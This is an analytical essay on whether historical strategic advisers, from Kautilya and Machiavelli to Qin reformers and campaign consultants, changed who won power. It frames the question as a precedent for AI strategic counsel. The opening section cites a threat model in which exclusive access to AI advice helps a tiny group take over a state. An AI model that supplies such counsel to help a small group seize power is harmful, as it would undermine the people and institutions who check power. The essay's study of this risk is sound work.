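# Court advisers, political technologists and consultants as precedents for AI strategic counsel

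## What strategic advisers do, and how to tell whether their advice mattered

Strategic counsel is advice on how to gain, keep or use political power, as distinct from carrying out that advice. Rulers and would-be rulers have taken it from writers of manuals, court ministers, military staffs, defence analysts and paid campaign consultants. In the former Soviet Union they also took it from "political technologists", who manipulate parties, media and elections for a living. Some of these advisers became famous for their clients' victories. It is hard to say how much of that fame they deserved, because a ruler with a celebrated adviser usually had other advantages too, such as an army, a full treasury or a divided opposition.

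AI makes it urgent to know whether strategic advice has affected who gains power. Gifted human strategists are rare, serve a few clients at most and have ambitions of their own. AI systems might supply similar advice cheaply and in bulk, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) includes exclusive access to it among the ways a tiny group might take over a state. If past advisers won power for people who would otherwise have failed, plentiful good advice is dangerous by itself. But if they mostly served people who already held offices and armies, the danger depends much more on who holds those.

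### Kinds of adviser

In *Leviathan*, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes distinguished command from counsel. A person commands when he says "do this" and gives no reason beyond his own will, and counsels when he argues from the benefit to the listener. Hobbes reasoned that nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it. If that person has promised to follow the advice, it has become a command. We can apply this distinction to any historical case by asking whether the client could have refused the advice and lost only its benefit.

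- A pure adviser passes the test. He may be a confidant, a tutor, a travelling scholar or the author of a book. He can only persuade, and the ruler decides.
- A chief minister advises and also commands. He appoints officials, raises taxes and signs orders in the ruler's name.
- A planning staff is an organisation. It has files, a division of labour and a way of training successors, so its plans do not depend on any one member's talent.
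- A consultant sells advice for a fee, often to several clients at once, and moves on when the contract ends. Many consultants also make the advertisements or run the voter lists, which is execution and not counsel.

People move between these roles. A confidant who becomes a minister starts to get results by decree, and later writers may attribute those results to his cleverness.

Hobbes also thought a pure adviser's advice was "always suspected", because counsellors serve a state in place of memory but, unlike memory, have interests of their own. He thought someone who pressed his advice hard probably wanted something out of it himself.

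### What comes bundled with advice

Advisers usually also hold office or supply a ruler with force, money or information, and any of these can produce a victory without the advice.

The effect of advice is hard to separate from the effects of other kinds of power, most obviously office. When a minister recommends a reform and then dismisses the governors who resist it, the reform may succeed because of the dismissals. Force raises the same difficulty in military cases, since a coup planner who brings a regiment contributes troops as well as a plan. Money is a problem especially in modern campaigns, because candidates who can afford the best-known strategists can also afford more advertising, and a comparison of clients with non-clients includes the effects of both.

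An adviser's judgement is hard to separate from their information, because good advice depends on both. Hobbes pointed out that nobody can advise well on foreign affairs without seeing the letters, intelligence reports and treaty records, which only people admitted by the sovereign can see. An insider may therefore look wiser than an outsider of equal judgement. The fair comparison is with another competent person who had read the same papers.

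We should credit the advice only with the difference the adviser's judgement made, since the client would have had the same office, troops, money and files without him.

### The counterfactual, selection and offsetting advice

That difference depends on what would have happened to the same ruler without the adviser, which nobody can observe. In Campaigns & Elections' *How to Judge Your Consultant*, the political scientists Gregory Martin and Zachary Peskowitz describe the same problem in American elections, where history cannot be rerun with the same candidate and race but a different consultant. Rulers also rarely lack other advice. A king who lost his favourite strategist would have turned to the second-best one, or to his own judgement. If either would have led him to much the same plan, the favourite added little, however good the plan was.

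A writer for Good Authority, a political science site, argues that individual leaders matter least when decisions are routine or when an emergency leaves only one sensible course, and more in the ambiguous cases between. The same is presumably true of their advisers.

Advice must also change what the client does before it can change what happens to him. Political consultants probably do change how candidates campaign. Nyhan and Montgomery (2014) used federal campaign finance records to map which consulting firms worked for which candidates for the US House of Representatives, and found that candidates who shared consultants were more likely to campaign in similar ways. The finding doesn't show whether the consultants' advice wins more votes.

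Selection effects can make advisers look more influential than they are, either because strong clients and good advisers find each other or because people only make the attempts that look promising. Martin and Peskowitz describe the first mechanism: better candidates have more resources to hire better consultants, and better consultants can be choosier about candidates. According to the dissertation *Is Winning Everything?*, existing research shows that consultants tend to help candidates win larger shares of the vote. Sorting could produce at least part of that pattern even if the consultants did nothing useful. The second mechanism probably matters more for coups and usurpations. Plotters with no real chance of success mostly don't try, so the attempts that historians can study are the ones that were more likely to succeed.

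Selection inflates an adviser's apparent influence. Offsetting advice hides real influence: when both sides of a contest have good advisers, the effects cancel in the outcome. A simple way to write this is

margin = fundamentals + A − B + luck

where the fundamentals are conditions such as the economy, incumbency and party loyalty that shape an election before any campaign begins, A is what good advice adds for one side, and B is what it adds for the other. Suppose A and B are both three points. The margin then looks exactly as it would if neither side had taken any advice, and an observer might conclude that advisers are useless. Yet a side that dismissed its adviser would lose three points.

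Berry and Fowler (2021) point out in *Leadership or luck?* that if competition lets only capable people into office, and they all perform equally well, a statistical test will find no leader effects, even though replacing one of them with a random person could do real damage. So good advice should matter most when only one side has it.

### How long a record would settle it?

Suppose an adviser has ten clients, each with an 80% chance of winning whatever the adviser tells him, because the adviser picks incumbents in safe seats or princes with the larger army. On average, eight will win. The adviser can then truthfully advertise an 80% success rate, even though his advice did not improve any client's chances.

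Suppose an adviser's counsel has no effect, and each of his ten clients has an 80% chance of winning anyway. The chance that all ten win is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so around eleven in a hundred such advisers would have perfect records. An adviser who raised each client's chance to 85%, which would be a valuable service, would have a perfect record about 20% of the time. A perfect record is therefore less than twice as likely for the useful adviser as for the useless one, which makes it weak evidence that an adviser's counsel helped.

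How many contests would tell the two apart? *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers, contains the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Two conventions go into it. A 5% significance level means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of announcing a difference when none exists, and 80% power means having a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference when it is real. These correspond to the multipliers 1.960 and 0.842. With win rates of 0.80 and 0.85, whose average is 0.825, the number of contests needed in each group is

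n = [1.960 × √(2 × 0.825 × 0.175) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 906

An adviser who took on ten contests a year would need about ninety years to supply his half of the comparison. Even if someone knew the 80% baseline exactly and had to count only the adviser's own record, they would still need around 470 contests. A chief minister or a coup planner has a handful in a lifetime.

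Larger effects are easier to detect. If an adviser raised clients' chances of winning from 50% to 80%, the difference would stand out after about 39 contests in each group, which a busy campaign firm could manage. A long record can therefore show whether an adviser has a very large effect, but it can fail to reveal one that is modest but useful. The calculation also assumes that the advisers being compared had equally strong clients. Adding contests reduces noise but doesn't correct for selection, so an adviser who worked in nine hundred safe seats would have a high win rate even if the advice made no difference.

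Martin and Peskowitz recommend a partial remedy in Campaigns & Elections, which is to judge consultants by vote share relative to expectations rather than by wins. If the district, the opponent, the national mood and incumbency pointed to 40% and the candidate got 45%, that is some evidence that the consultant helped, even if the candidate lost. They borrow the idea from "value-added" measures of teachers, which adjust pupils' test scores for where the pupils started. The method helps a good deal with American congressional races but much less with a palace coup, which has no vote share and no agreed forecast to compare the outcome with.

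Even with plenty of data, chance can make leaders seem to matter more than they do. Berry and Fowler measured how much of the variation in an outcome lined up with who was in charge, then shuffled the order in which the leaders had served, keeping each one's length of tenure, and measured again. For American mayors and city employment, the shuffled terms still seemed to explain 61% of the variation on average, and the real terms did no better. Cities have long booms and slumps, and whoever is mayor at the time gets the credit. Using the same test, Berry and Fowler did find that national leaders affect their economies, more so in autocracies, and that sports coaches affect results. But coaches pick the team and give orders, so they resemble ministers more than advisers.

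Hereditary monarchy offers something closer to an experiment on whether a ruler's ability matters. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer studied European rulers from roughly 1000 to 1800 who inherited their thrones. Generations of inbreeding had made some of them less able, for reasons that contemporaries did not understand and that had little to do with the state of the country. Using inbreeding to isolate differences in ability, Ottinger and Voigtländer estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in a ruler's cognitive ability led to about 16% more territory and 14% more urban population. Where parliaments or other institutions constrained the monarch, ability made almost no difference.

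These results are about rulers, who chose their own advisers. Choosing them well may even be part of how a ruler's ability affected outcomes. Ottinger and Voigtländer quote one historian who thought Carlos II of Spain incapable of selecting his ministers or keeping them in power, and another who praised the far abler Carlos III for choosing capable ones. A good minister under Carlos III is therefore partly a sign of a good king, and it would be a mistake to treat the minister's contribution as independent of the king's ability.

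### Four answers

People who have thought about how much advisers matter tend to give one of four answers. More than one can be true, and different answers may fit different kinds of adviser.

One view is that counsel decides outcomes, because the right plan lets a weak side beat a strong one. This applies to advisers the Victorian writer Thomas Carlyle's idea that history is the biography of great men. If it is correct, a client's fortunes should improve when the adviser arrives and decline when he leaves, even if the client's army and treasury stay the same. Even the most famous cases are open to dispute. Friedman and Zeckhauser begin *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion* by asking whether Napoleon was a strategic genius or just lucky, and Napoleon, unlike an adviser, commanded the troops himself.

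The opposite answer is that counsel hardly matters. Tolstoy called leaders "history's slaves", a description that would apply to their advisers too. A more practical version is that war and politics are too complex for plans to survive. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts replied to ten criticisms of this general sort but still concluded that any particular strategy has weak prospects. For elections, The New Republic's *The Myth Of Political Consultants* put the consultant's contribution at one or two percentage points if everything goes extraordinarily well, and ranked consultants a distant fifth among the things that decide a race. That is a journalist's estimate, not a measurement. One or two points would also decide a close election, so advice that hardly matters on average can still matter in the contests people remember.

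A third answer is that counsel multiplies the power a ruler already has. Niccolò Machiavelli took something like this position in *The Prince*. He thought that an unwise prince will never take good advice unless he happens to hand everything to one very prudent man, who would soon take the state from him. A prince with several advisers and no judgement of his own cannot reconcile their advice or see through their private interests. Machiavelli concluded that good counsel comes from the prince's wisdom, not the other way round. If so, the same adviser should look brilliant beside a ruler with soldiers, money and sense, and ineffective beside an exile. The finding that ability mattered only in unconstrained monarchs fits this answer fairly well, though it concerns the ability of rulers, not of their advisers.

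The last answer is that counsel mainly lends legitimacy. A ruler may hire a famous strategist, a learned minister or a foreign firm so that officials, investors or rivals will believe that his decisions are competent or that he is likely to win. The advice then hardly matters, and the ruler may have decided already. Only this answer implies that the benefit should begin when the appointment becomes public, before anyone has followed any advice, and that a brilliant adviser whom the ruler consults in secret should bring none of it.

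## Manuals of statecraft from Kautilya to Machiavelli

A manual of statecraft is a book of instructions for rulers. It is the easiest kind of advice to separate from everything else an adviser supplies, because a ruler who reads it gains only what its author wrote down. If advice alone can win power, some of the evidence should come from rulers who had a good manual.

A manual can contain names for recurring situations, checklists, procedures, and stories about rulers who did well or badly. Copies are fairly cheap and outlast the author. But he can't include what he doesn't know, such as how many horsemen the neighbouring king has this spring or which general is in debt. The reader can't ask him questions either, and has to work out alone which of the book's situations he is in, which is often the hard part.

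### How the Arthashastra works

The Arthashastra is a Sanskrit treatise of about 5,300 sentences in fifteen books, covering subjects from mining and taxes to assassination. It is traditionally attributed to Kautilya, a convenient name for whoever wrote any given part. According to McClish's *The History of the Arthaśāstra* (2019), it is the only surviving treatise from ancient India's expert tradition of statecraft, and it takes the viewpoint of a royal counsellor. It does not refer to any particular ruler or kingdom, as Scroll.in's *The Arthasastra is a manual of statecraft* notes, so any king could use it.

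Kautilya's foreign policy starts from a map with a king who wants to expand at the centre. The king next door is his enemy, because their interests collide, and the king on the far side of that enemy is his natural friend, because they share an enemy. The pattern continues in the direction he means to attack, with an enemy, a friend, the enemy's friend, the friend's friend, and a friend of the enemy's friend. Behind him are a king who may attack while he is away, a friend who can restrain that king, and an ally of each. There is also a "middle" king, who borders both him and his enemy and is strong enough to help or crush either, and a "neutral" king further off who is stronger still. Counting himself, that makes a circle of twelve kings. Each has ministers, a countryside, forts, a treasury and an army, so the full inventory has 12 kings and 60 assets, or 72 items in all.

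Kautilya then gives six policies and a rule for choosing each one. The king should

- make peace by treaty when the other king is stronger;
- make war when the other king is weaker;
- stay put when neither can hurt the other;
- march when he has some special advantage;
- seek a third king's protection when he can't defend himself;
- make peace with one king and war on another when he needs a partner to reach his goal.

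If peace and war promise the same gain, Kautilya prefers peace, because war costs men and money and keeps the king away from home.

All of this depends on information, which the king gets from spies. Kautilya tells him to recruit some agents who stay in one place, under cover as students, farmers, traders or holy men, and others who travel, including assassins, poisoners and wandering nuns. The agents should not know one another, and the king should believe a report when three of them agree on it. He should also test his own ministers. In one test, the king pretends to dismiss a priest, who then invites each minister to join a plot, and the ministers who refuse pass.

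Any competent clerk can apply Kautilya's three-report rule from the written text. The six policies are stated just as definitely but are harder to apply, because they depend on an estimate of which king is stronger, and in most wars at least one side has presumably got that wrong. Kautilya offers a checklist for making the estimate, but readers have to apply it to their own circumstances.

### Did the book make an empire?

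According to legend, the Brahmin Chanakya helped Chandragupta Maurya overthrow the Nanda kings in about 321 BCE and then served as his chief minister. The Arthashastra closes with the claim that its author rescued the country from the Nandas. If that is true, the treatise looks like the plan behind one of the largest empires of the ancient world, and it would be the best example of a manual that won somebody a throne.

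Scholars began to doubt that Kautilya wrote the Arthashastra within a few years of its first modern edition in 1909. R. P. Kangle, who edited and translated the text in the 1960s, still saw no convincing reason to reject the attribution. In 1971 the historian Thomas Trautmann compared how often common words appeared in different parts of the treatise, because writers differ in such habits whatever their subject. He concluded that several people had written it, and provisionally dated the compilation to about 250 CE.

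The contents also point to a late date. Kautilya mentions coral from Alexandria, a trade that flourished in the early centuries CE, and he forbids wooden fortifications, although the Mauryan capital had wooden walls. The Caravan's *An Ancient Treatise and the Making of Modern India* reports that Patrick Olivelle, who published a new translation in 2013, used references to coral, gold and gold coins to date the lost source materials to between the mid-first century BCE and the mid-first century CE. McClish thinks the surviving text is a third-century CE revision of a treatise a few centuries older.

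Olivelle thinks a man named Kautilya compiled the first version of the Arthashastra and a later scholar reworked it, while McClish thinks the first author is unknown and Kautilya was the reviser. McClish's case for a single reviser is fairly weak, but several revisers would fit the rest of his account almost as well. On either view, the book was written at least two centuries too late to have helped Chandragupta.

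That rules out the book as a cause of the empire, but not the minister. Chanakya may have existed and been as shrewd as he is in the stories, but those stories date from between the fourth and eleventh centuries CE, so they are poor evidence of what he advised or whether it worked. The treatise's advice also suits a small kingdom among others of similar size, so it would be odd for an emperor's minister to have written it. Even if Chanakya wrote every word, he would also have held high office under a king with an army, so we couldn't credit the victory to the book.

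The Gupta kings, who came to power some five centuries after the Mauryas, had reason to believe in the link because they presented themselves as the Mauryas' heirs. Olivelle suspects that someone in their period added the claim about the Nandas.

Written advice can also serve the interests of the adviser or of those who later copy and edit it, so Hobbes's suspicion of counsellors applies to them too. McClish argues that the older treatise put no sacred law above the king, and that the reviser added passages obliging kings to uphold the hierarchy of social classes, with Brahmins at the top. In his dissertation, *Political Brahmanism and the state* (2009), he describes this ideology as promoting the political interests of the Brahmin community.

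### A vizier's manual

Nizam al-Mulk was vizier, or chief minister, to two Seljuk sultans, Alp Arslan and Malik-Shah, for nearly thirty years, while their empire stretched from Central Asia to the Mediterranean. He wrote the Siyasatnama, or Book of Government, around 1090, near the end of his career, after Malik-Shah asked for advice on how to improve the state.

Much of Nizam al-Mulk's Book of Government consists of an administrator's precautions. The sultan should move governors and holders of land grants every few years so that they don't become entrenched. He should recruit soldiers from several peoples so that no single group can coerce him, and he should never give one man two posts. Nizam al-Mulk also wanted informers in every province, though he recorded a very good objection from Alp Arslan, who had refused to have any. Alp Arslan argued that the sultan's friends would trust in their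 loyalty and not bother to cultivate an informer, while his enemies would bribe the informer, so the sultan would hear bad reports of his friends and good reports of his enemies. Nizam al-Mulk recommended informers anyway, but a reader who has seen the objection has to decide whether the rule suits his own court.

Nizam al-Mulk wrote the Siyasatnama at the end of his roughly thirty years as Seljuk vizier, so any credit for good government in that period should go to the minister who could appoint and dismiss people, not to the book. Its later chapters include complaints about men who held several posts at once and about the influence of women at court, which suggests that even in office, he couldn't get his own rules followed. An assassin killed him in October 1092, Sultan Malik-Shah died about a month later, and the sultan's sons and relatives fought over the succession.

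### Machiavelli on his own evidence

Machiavelli served the Florentine republic as a senior official and envoy from 1498 until 1512, when the Medici family returned to power and dismissed him. Early in 1513 their government had him tortured on suspicion of conspiracy, and he drafted *The Prince* later that year. Its dedicatory letter offers the book to Lorenzo de' Medici as a gift, and readers have traditionally taken the letter as a bid for a post. If so, it failed. The Medici eventually paid him to write a history of Florence, but they never gave him back his old position, and there is no sign that Lorenzo followed *The Prince* in governing.

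Machiavelli wrote that he knew no better advice for a new prince than the example of Cesare Borgia, whom he had observed while serving as an envoy. Borgia had built a state in central Italy with the money and authority of his father, Pope Alexander VI. When his captains mutinied, Borgia lured them to a meeting and had them killed. He also put a harsh governor in charge of the Romagna. Once the governor had restored order and everyone hated him, Borgia had him cut in two and left in a public square.

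Borgia lost nearly everything within months of his father's death in August 1503. Machiavelli blames extraordinary bad luck and a mistake. Borgia told him he had planned for everything that might happen when his father died, except that he would be close to death himself at the time. His mistake was to let the cardinals elect Julius II, a man his family had injured, and to trust Julius's promises. Machiavelli calls this error the cause of Borgia's final ruin and draws from it the rule that new favours don't make great men forget old injuries.

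The two explanations for Borgia's fall, bad luck and his own mistake, are hard to reconcile. If luck ruined him, good strategy was not enough to save him, and if the mistake did, he is a strange choice of model. A simpler reading is that Borgia's power came mostly from his father's office and ended with it. Machiavelli partly agrees, since he introduces Borgia as a man who acquired his state through fortune. On this reading, the case supports the view that strategy multiplies power a ruler already has.

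The second case is Machiavelli's own. He thought that mercenaries had ruined Italy and that a state needed soldiers drawn from its own people, and in 1506 he persuaded Florence to raise a militia from the surrounding countryside. In August 1512 a Spanish army attacked Prato, a town about ten miles from Florence, where several thousand militiamen formed most of the garrison. The Spanish were short of food and had very few guns. They opened a small breach in the wall, the militia fled, and the Spanish sacked the town. The Florentine government fell within days, which ended Machiavelli's career.

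A year later Machiavelli repeated the advice in *The Prince* without discussing Prato. He returned to the subject in *The Art of War*, where a speaker argues that one defeat doesn't prove a militia useless, because its organisers can find what went wrong and correct it. The argument is fair, since these were part-time soldiers facing veterans, and hired troops might have run too. In his *Discourses* he instead blamed the Florentines for being too proud to accept the terms the hungry Spanish had offered.

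Each of these excuses is reasonable, but they make the rule very hard to refute, because a prince's success in following it counts as evidence for it, while his failure is blamed on following it badly. Any maxim that depends on good execution has the same problem, and two cases picked by the maxim's own author can't resolve it.

### Forty-six books of advice

Most manuals are much less famous than these, and more pious. Scholars call the genre "mirrors for princes" because the ruler was supposed to examine himself in them. *Mirrors for Princes and Sultans* (Blaydes, Grimmer and McQueen, 2018) compares 46 such works, including the *Siyasatnama* and *The Prince*. They were written between the sixth and seventeenth centuries, 25 in Christian Europe and 21 in the Islamic world.

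The researchers divided the books into 9,838 short sections and counted how often each of 2,124 words appeared in each section, ignoring word order and merging synonyms and equivalents such as "God" and "Allah". A topic model, a statistical method that groups passages by the words they share, then sorted the sections into sixty narrow topics within four broad themes. The researchers chose the number of topics and interpreted them, but the model produced the groupings. The art of rulership took up about 37% of the average book, personal virtues and relationships 24%, religion 22%, and political geography and the natural world 17%.

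Only a little of the advice in these manuals is strategic. In the average book, 1.3% of the text covers the topic that Blaydes and colleagues connect with acquiring and exercising power, while 6% covers the duties and character of exemplary kings. With their topics on keeping power, war, foreign relations, battle and reason of state included, the strategic topics make up just under 10%. The boundaries between topics are rough, since a story about a good king may contain plenty of strategy. Still, most of these writers seem to have been trying to improve the ruler's character, on the theory that a virtuous king made a prosperous kingdom.

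Authors also wrote mirrors to get promoted or to strengthen their ties with the royal family. A ruler who received such a book generously was publicly endorsing the virtues in it, which reflected well on him whether or not he read it. In those cases the book served mainly to legitimize his rule.

The study found that religious themes declined steadily in the Christian books, faster after about 1150 to 1200, and stayed roughly level in the Muslim ones. In the Muslim books, the largest topics changed direction around 1100, which the researchers tentatively link to the arrival of Turkic and later Mongol rulers. They conclude that *The Prince* looks less like a sudden break with religious statecraft than like the end of its long decline.

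That conclusion is about vocabulary. A model that ignores word order may treat a passage recommending cruelty much like one condemning it, so *The Prince* could continue a trend in how much authors wrote about God and still break sharply with what they told princes to do. The researchers also warn that they had few texts for any one period. They used only books available in English, though they checked that these resembled untranslated ones. In *Murder in the Archive*, McQueen is open about the damage the method does to texts. Describing a similar study of English texts from Hobbes's time, she writes that the work turns "from the mundane to the murderous" once she starts processing them.

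### Is codified advice weak?

One good reason to expect little from any book of rules for rulers is that the rules can seem to conflict. Machiavelli warns princes not to trust great men they have injured, and cites Borgia's fall as proof. Later in the same book he observes that new princes have often found former enemies more loyal than their first supporters, provided those enemies need the prince's support to keep their position. A pope didn't need Borgia's support, so the two rules are compatible. But Borgia would have had to recognize in 1503, while ill and under pressure, that this condition was what mattered.

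Adding more rules doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody has to judge when those apply too. Immanuel Kant made this argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he remarked that a doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules and still stumble in applying them. Before discussing whether princes should disarm their subjects or build fortresses, Machiavelli likewise admits that nobody can give a definite answer without knowing the particulars of the state.

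Rivals can read the same manual. Kautilya's circle of kings puts each king at the centre and treats his neighbours as enemies, so if two neighbours both own the treatise, each will seek allies on the other's far side and the advice will be offsetting. Some advice loses all its value once it is known. Kautilya recommends treaties that the king means to break when he is stronger, and a neighbour who has read that passage will want hostages. Publication can even help the people the advice is meant to be used against. Francis Bacon thought honest people needed writers like Machiavelli because they couldn't guard against tricks they didn't know about, and Edward Luttwak's 1968 handbook on coups was as available to governments as to the plotters who hoped to overthrow them.

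Defenders of manuals reply that these objections mistake the books' purpose. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, wrote that theory should educate the mind of the future commander, not accompany him to the battlefield. On this view, a manual gives its reader a stock of cases and a habit of asking the right questions, and he does his own thinking when he has to act. The books fit this description fairly well. The first book of the *Arthashastra* covers training, including the king's, and most of *The Prince* consists of examples that Machiavelli argues over. It also matters less if rivals have the same manual, since two people can study the same cases and come away with different skill.

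The reply is persuasive, but it leaves manuals with a smaller role in winning power. Training takes time and a willingness to learn, and rulers often lack both. The Kamandakiya Nitisara, a later Indian work that scholars have called a summary of the Arthashastra, keeps the parts on foreign policy and war but leaves out law and administration. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Social, Political & Economic Landscapes in Kautilya's Arthashastra*, some believe it was meant for kings too busy to read the original. If a manual works by improving judgement, it will tend to help most those rulers who can learn and have the power to act on what they learn, and many of them would probably have done well without it.

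## Travelling strategists and reformers in China's Warring States

Many travelling advisers worked in China during the Warring States period (453 to 221 BCE), when seven large kingdoms fought one another until one of them, Qin, conquered the other six. Unlike the author of a manual, a travelling adviser could ask about the ruler's army and treasury and change his advice when the situation changed.

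Before the Warring States period, ministers had mostly inherited their posts. By the end of the fifth century BCE the great noble families had largely destroyed one another, and rulers began to hire from a wider group called *shi*, or "men of service". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy*, these men owed their positions more to ability than to birth. A man who failed to interest one king could try another. The general Wu Qi worked for three states. Shang Yang, who became the most famous reformer of the age, started as a junior official in Wei. The king there reportedly ignored a dying minister's advice either to promote him or to kill him, and Shang Yang went west to Qin.

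These travelling advisers offered kings two kinds of help. The first was diplomatic schemes, which set out whom to befriend, deceive or attack that year. A scheme soon stopped being useful, and rivals could hire someone to counter it. The second was institutional reform, meaning new ways to count, tax, recruit and promote people, which could keep working after the adviser had left or died.

Rulers found it hard to judge the quality of advisers. The *Book of Lord Shang*, a collection of writings by Shang Yang and his followers, complains that a man's supporters manufacture his reputation, so that rulers honour him before he has achieved anything. Advisers also had reasons to exaggerate. In 237 BCE, the king of Qin ordered foreign advisers to leave. Li Si, who came from Chu, tried to keep his job by writing a memorial to the king that credited Shang Yang and other foreigners with Qin's past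 successes. His account may have been accurate, and the king cancelled the order.

### Shang Yang's programme in Qin

Qin was weaker than its main rivals when Duke Xiao came to power in about 361 BCE, and it had recently lost a good deal of land to Wei. The duke invited anyone with a plan for restoring its strength to come forward. Shang Yang persuaded him and began his reforms in 356 BCE. Most of the biographical detail about Shang Yang and the other advisers comes from Sima Qian, a historian who wrote around 100 BCE and favoured dramatic stories.

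Shang Yang began by finding out who lived in Qin. He extended the household registers that the previous duke had started, which officials used to identify whom to conscript and tax. He also doubled the tax on families whose grown sons stayed at home, which pushed the sons to start their own farms. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Victoria Hui describes a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that let the Qin court reach individual households.

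Shang Yang then grouped households in fives and tens and punished anyone who failed to report a neighbour's crime. Villagers did much of the policing themselves, so the state needed fewer officials to control a large territory. The system presumably also made it harder for deserters and tax evaders to hide.

His third measure replaced inherited status with ranks earned in battle, eventually twenty of them. A soldier who cut off an enemy's head could rise a rank, which brought land, servants and legal privileges, such as paying a fine to avoid mutilation. Families couldn't fully inherit these ranks, so sons had to fight for their own. Even the duke's relatives lost their noble standing if they had no military merit. Conscripts now had a strong reason to fight, and the ruler no longer had to reserve land and offices for nobles who did nothing for him.

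To feed the army, Shang Yang also exempted households from forced labour if they produced a lot of grain or cloth, and threatened to enslave people who went into trade or were poor through idleness. People could also buy a rank with surplus grain. Qin gave land to every registered man and, according to Hui, taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence. She cites one estimate that the tax took nearly two-thirds of a household's output, but warns that historians have not analysed the total burden systematically.

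Some of Shang Yang's programme was bad advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Qin's later policy makers gave up on suppressing commerce, and that some military ideas in the *Book of Lord Shang* are naive, such as having commanders focus on counting each soldier's merits instead of directing the battle. People who corrected Shang Yang therefore helped build the system that eventually conquered China.

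Shang Yang did much more than advise Duke Xiao, who gave him the highest office in Qin and command of armies. In 341 BCE, Qin's commander, whom Sima Qian identifies as Shang Yang, invited his opponent from Wei to peace talks, took him prisoner and then seized territory with little fighting.

### The same ideas in Wei and Chu

Shang Yang's ideas had a precedent in Wei, where Li Kui, chief minister two generations earlier, had tried to raise farm output and strengthen the state through law. The *Book of Han*, a history from the first century CE, preserves a calculation attributed to him that a family of five on a standard plot ended an ordinary year 450 coins short after tax, food, clothing and festivals. Li Kui therefore had the state buy grain in good years and sell it in bad ones, so that farmers could afford to stay on the land.

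Li Kui's programme seems to have worked for a while. Wei was the first state to dominate the Warring States period, and it took land from Qin. But its rulers then attacked Zhao and Han, Qi intervened both times, and Wei suffered decisive defeats. Hui thinks Qin modelled its reforms largely on Wei's and carried them out more thoroughly.

Wu Qi tried something similar in Chu in the 380s BCE. He took back the ranks and stipends of noble families after three generations, dismissed surplus officials and spent the savings on soldiers. When his patron, King Dao, died in 381, the nobles killed Wu Qi almost at once. Han Fei, a political thinker of the third century BCE, wrote that Chu dropped Wu Qi's measures and fell into disorder, while Qin kept Shang Yang's and grew rich.

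This comparison suggests that enforcement mattered more than the idea. All three states had access to much the same programme, but in Qin one duke supported it for about eighteen years and his successor kept it. By then many soldiers and officials probably owed their positions to the new system, whereas Wu Qi's reforms had made enemies but ended before many people could benefit from them. Three cases can't settle the matter, though, because the states differed in many other ways.

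Without Shang Yang, Duke Xiao might well have found someone else to reform Qin, since he was already looking for a reformer and other people knew Wei's methods. But a substitute might have been less stubborn. When the crown prince broke one of the new laws, Shang Yang punished the prince's tutors, which showed everyone that the laws applied at court. His most valuable contribution may have been enforcing the reforms, which he could do only because the duke let him.

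### How much the reforms explain

Hui counted the wars involving at least one great power. Between 656 and 357 BCE, Qin started 11 of 161 wars, or about one every 27 years. Between 356 and 221 BCE it started 51 of 95, more than one every three years, and won 47 of the 51. She attributes this change mainly to the reforms, together with diplomacy that divided Qin's enemies and with extreme ruthlessness. Qin's armies killed defeated soldiers en masse so that the losing state couldn't recover.

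The 92% win rate overstates Qin's strength because Qin often chose to attack states that were already fighting someone else. Political consultants who take safe seats inflate their win rates in much the same way. Qin didn't catch up with Qi until 288 BCE, fifty years after Shang Yang's death, so several generations of kings, generals and officials also deserve some of the credit for its rise.

Geography is a rival explanation, since Qin lay in the far west behind mountains and a few defensible passes, while Wei sat in the middle with enemies on several sides. Hui responds to geographical arguments about China and Europe, rather than Qin and Wei, by pointing out that the lands Qin unified also had large rivers and mountain ranges. She adds that Qin's remote position made conquest harder because its armies had to travel so far, and that Qin coped by first seizing nearby territory to use as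 a base. Geography alone can't explain why Qin became much more aggressive and successful after 356, since it had the same mountains before. But it may well explain why reform worked better in Qin than in Wei.

Timing probably mattered too. Qin started late, so it could copy measures that other states had tested for centuries. It could also claim, fairly credibly, that it only wanted its old position back. For decades Qi looked more dangerous, and Qin helped turn the other states against it. Qin became the obvious threat only after an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BCE, and by then most of its other rivals were badly weakened.

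Some scholars give more weight to war. According to Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*, the theory that war builds states is still dominant, and frequent wars in this period led to unification under Qin. Constant war explains why so many rulers wanted reformers, but not why Qin won, since its rivals were also constantly at war.

### Su Qin, Zhang Yi and the alliances

The period's diplomats argued over two policies. The "vertical" policy was to unite the weaker states, which lay roughly north to south, in an alliance against Qin. The "horizontal" policy was for a state to make its own east-west arrangement with Qin, which Qin encouraged to break up alliances against it.

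In the traditional story, Su Qin persuaded six kings to form a vertical alliance, held office in all six states at once, carrying the seals of each, and kept Qin behind its passes for fifteen years. Zhang Yi, his former fellow student, then took Qin's side and persuaded the kings to leave the alliance one by one. If the story were true, two clever speakers would each have decided the balance of power in China.

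In 1973, archaeologists found a silk manuscript at Mawangdui, in a tomb sealed in 168 BCE. It undermines the story that Zhang Yi undid Su Qin's alliance. Blanford's *Discovery of lost eloquence* reports that the manuscript contains 27 accounts of political and military strategy, only 11 of which have parallels in the two well-known texts about the period. The letters and conversations connected with Su Qin place him mostly after Zhang Yi, who died in about 310 BCE. If that is right, Zhang Yi died too early to have undone the alliance.

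The manuscript also gives Su Qin a different job. In a letter that Blanford translates, he is working inside the government of Qi as an agent of the king of Yan. He plans to stop Qi from plotting against Yan or, failing that, to damage relations between Qi and Zhao. He says that in five years Qi has often sent out its armies but has never plotted against Yan. He also claims to have got Qi and Zhao to agree to attack Qin, so the tradition that he organised states against Qin may have some basis. But if he did help to isolate Qi, he may have benefited Qin by weakening its strongest rival.

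The letter is weak evidence that Su Qin's schemes worked. It is an adviser's defence of his own record to a client who had begun to doubt him, and Qi may have left Yan alone for other reasons. The manuscript may also be an unreliable record of his words. *蘇秦의 서신과 戰國故事의 저작 양상*, a Korean study of another letter in the collection, calls that letter controversial and examines its nature and date.

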